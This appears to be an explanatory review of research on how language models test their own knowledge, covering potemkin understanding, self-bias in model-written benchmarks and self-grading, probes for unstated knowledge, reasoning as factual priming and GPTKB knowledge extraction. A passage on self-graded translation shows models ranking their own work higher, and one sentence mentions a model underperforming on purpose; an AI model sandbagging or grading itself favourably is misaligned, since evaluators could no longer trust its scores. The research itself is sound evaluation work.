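Researchers can use a model to test its own consistency without an answer key. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) did this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* to study whether models can apply concepts that they can define. They call a failure a *potemkin* if people would not expect it from a model that had defined the concept correctly. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades built to look like real settlements.

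They first tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. People supplied or checked most of the labels. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40 percent of the tasks that required writing an example and 40 percent of those that required editing one.

In a second experiment, each model wrote either an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme. In a separate conversation, the researchers showed the model its own text and asked whether it was an example. The *incoherence* score is twice the share of cases in which the two responses disagree, so 0 means they always agree and 1 is the score expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64, contradicting itself in 32 percent of cases. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03, contradicting itself in 1.5 percent of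 cases.

A contradiction proves that at least one of the two responses was wrong, but not which one. Agreement proves much less, since someone who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write wrong haikus and approve all of them. The two experiments together show how large this problem is. The error rates in the table cover only concepts the model had defined correctly.

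| Model | Incoherence | Errors when writing examples | Errors when editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 39% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 62% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 38% | 35% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest errors of both kinds but contradicted itself almost as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself, yet it failed about half the editing tasks. The tasks in the two experiments were not identical, and each error rate is uncertain by several points, but low incoherence is still a poor guide to which model applies the concepts correctly.

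Mancoridis and colleagues also built a fully automatic test. When a model answered a benchmark question correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them and grade the answers. To detect models that approve every answer, they also had it write slightly wrong answers and grade those. The average score was 0.62 on the same doubled scale, so the grades differed from the expected ones in 31 percent of cases.

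In one example, the model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then wrongly rejected that answer when grading it. The researchers describe their rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the method misses every case in which the model approves its own mistake. That holds as long as the questions are sound, since an ambiguous question can also produce a disagreement. The researchers did not see ambiguity as a significant problem in the questions they read.

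### Higher scores on tests a model wrote

Errors that a model repeats also distort comparisons between models. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, then gave every test to all seven. Since some tests are harder than others, they divided each model's score by the average score of the group. They define *self-bias* as

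relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test.

If a model scores 60 percent on the human-written test and the average is 50, its relative score is 1.2. If it then scores 65 on its own test, where the average is also 50, its relative score there is 1.3 and its self-bias is 0.1. Measured self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

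To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues then had each model rephrase human-written questions, write new questions for another model to rephrase and label, or supply only the answer key to human-written questions. The answer keys accounted for 67 percent of the combined effect in mathematics and 80 percent in language understanding. For example, a model that drops decimals will do so in both the key and the test, so its answer is marked correct. The model's own wording and choice of subjects had much smaller effects.

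A second model can catch many of these errors if it makes different ones. Several models rephrased one another's questions and helped correct one another's answer keys, and the researchers gave less weight to tests that seemed more biased. With these changes, the correlation between the results and those of human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

Correcting the answer keys is impossible for tasks without a single right answer. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, and all three models translated every text. The model that had written the texts then graded the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first.

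Each of the three models ranked itself higher than the other two ranked it, by 0.26 places for Gemini, 0.29 for GPT-4.1 and 0.55 for Claude. When an independent program graded the translations instead, Claude's advantage fell to 0.09 places but GPT-4.1's only to 0.24. Claude's bias therefore came mostly from its grading, while GPT-4.1's came mostly from the texts it wrote.

Models write less varied text in languages they know poorly. 22 percent of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases many times, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. A badly posed task can thus favour the model that wrote it.

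The paper reports that the bias nearly disappears for chatbot requests in English and Korean. This is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the other models ranked it in both languages, close to its 0.22 in Bemba. So writing the test in a widely used language doesn't reliably prevent the bias. Strong models ranked three clearly weaker open models more reliably, all putting them in the same order.

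### Facts that a model recognises but never states

The tests so far can find only abilities that show up in what the model writes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model knows but doesn't express in its answers. They pair each correct answer to a question with incorrect ones, and measure knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher.

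One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. This is confusing because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. There were two correct candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" by far the highest probability, and its probabilities ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly. When the model was asked whether each answer was true, its probability of "True" ranked five pairs correctly. A probe of its activations ranked all eight correctly.

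They ran this comparison on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with 8, 7 and 9 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They trained the probe on other questions. On average, it found 40 percent more knowledge than the best method based on the model's output probabilities. The difference was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama.

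On 56 percent of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. On 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never produced it. Even pass@1,000 can therefore miss a fact that the model has stored. As in the experiments of Davidson and colleagues, this is recognition rather than recall, and it requires someone else to supply the answer.

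The probe improved accuracy only slightly when the correct answer was not added to the candidates. A single answer by the usual method was correct 21.2 percent of the time, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 percent. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0 percent, but a self-written test cannot achieve the extra 8.3 points because they depend on supplying that answer. The probe was also trained on questions with known answers, so its use is not pure self-assessment.

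### Retrieving a fact by writing about related ones

A model may be able to recall some of these facts if it writes something else first. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with and without written reasoning on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which need only one fact. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, often by more at larger *k*, up to the limit of 100 attempts. On one set, it nearly doubled Qwen's pass@k. Reasoning did not help more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, so the gain does not seem to come from breaking a problem into steps.

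Part of the gain comes from having more text to process before answering. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy on one attempt from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other. Writing the sentence once helped less, which shows that length matters as well as the switch to reasoning mode. But very long repetitions stopped helping, and none matched real reasoning.

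The content of the reasoning must therefore matter too. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had recalled, removed statements that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This short list recovered most of the gain in pass@k, an effect they call *factual priming*. However, they removed a mention of the answer only if the statement linked it to the question. A list for the Volvo question could still say that Volvo Buses is a Swedish company. Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing the right name among a few candidates, which would again be recognition.

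Priming can also mislead the model. When the reasoning contained an invented fact, the final answer was more likely to be wrong. A model that writes a question and then reasons about it can introduce an error at either stage.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) offers evidence that reasoning mostly retrieves stored facts rather than helping the model guess. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the study classed as stored but not directly recalled, compared with 5 to 15 percent of those it classed as not stored. Reasoning helped most with rare facts. In Gemini 3 Pro, it improved recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

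A model may still fail to recall facts it has learned when it reasons in its default way. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models recalled more when the prompt explicitly told them to think step by step, an instruction they do not need in mathematics. A wrong answer in a self-written quiz can therefore mean that the model's reasoning failed to retrieve a fact it had learned, even if the model is not underperforming on purpose.

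### Questioning a model until it has described millions of things

A more ambitious project, GPTKB, tries to write down as much of a model's factual knowledge as possible. As *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes it, the program starts with one subject and asks the model for three-part facts about it, such as "France, capital, Paris". The model then picks out the named things in its answers. Each becomes a new subject and the process repeats, so the questions don't come from a fixed list. Later steps merge duplicate names and relations.

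The first large run questioned GPT-4o-mini, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush as the topic. It produced 101 million of these three-part statements about 2.9 million things in 27 hours, for $3,500. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the run with GPT-4.1 and collected 100 million statements for $14,000. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) separates things that share a name while it collects the statements, and contains 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million things. The three runs differ in method as well as model, so the totals do not rank the models by knowledge.

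This approach can reach facts that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) gives this as the approach's main advantage over fixed tests. The original paper, *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), calls the result a lower bound on the model's knowledge, because a better prompt might bring out more. Only true statements count toward this bound, but the collection includes everything the model asserts, so false statements add to the total and invented names can become subjects for further questions.

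The search also depends on what the model mentions. The program stopped the first run after ten steps from Vannevar Bush, and it could visit only what an earlier answer had named. If the model can recognise "Volvo Buses" as the maker of the B58 but never writes it, a larger budget for the same questions is unlikely to add that fact to the collection. Someone who already knows the answer can check with one question whether the model recognises it.
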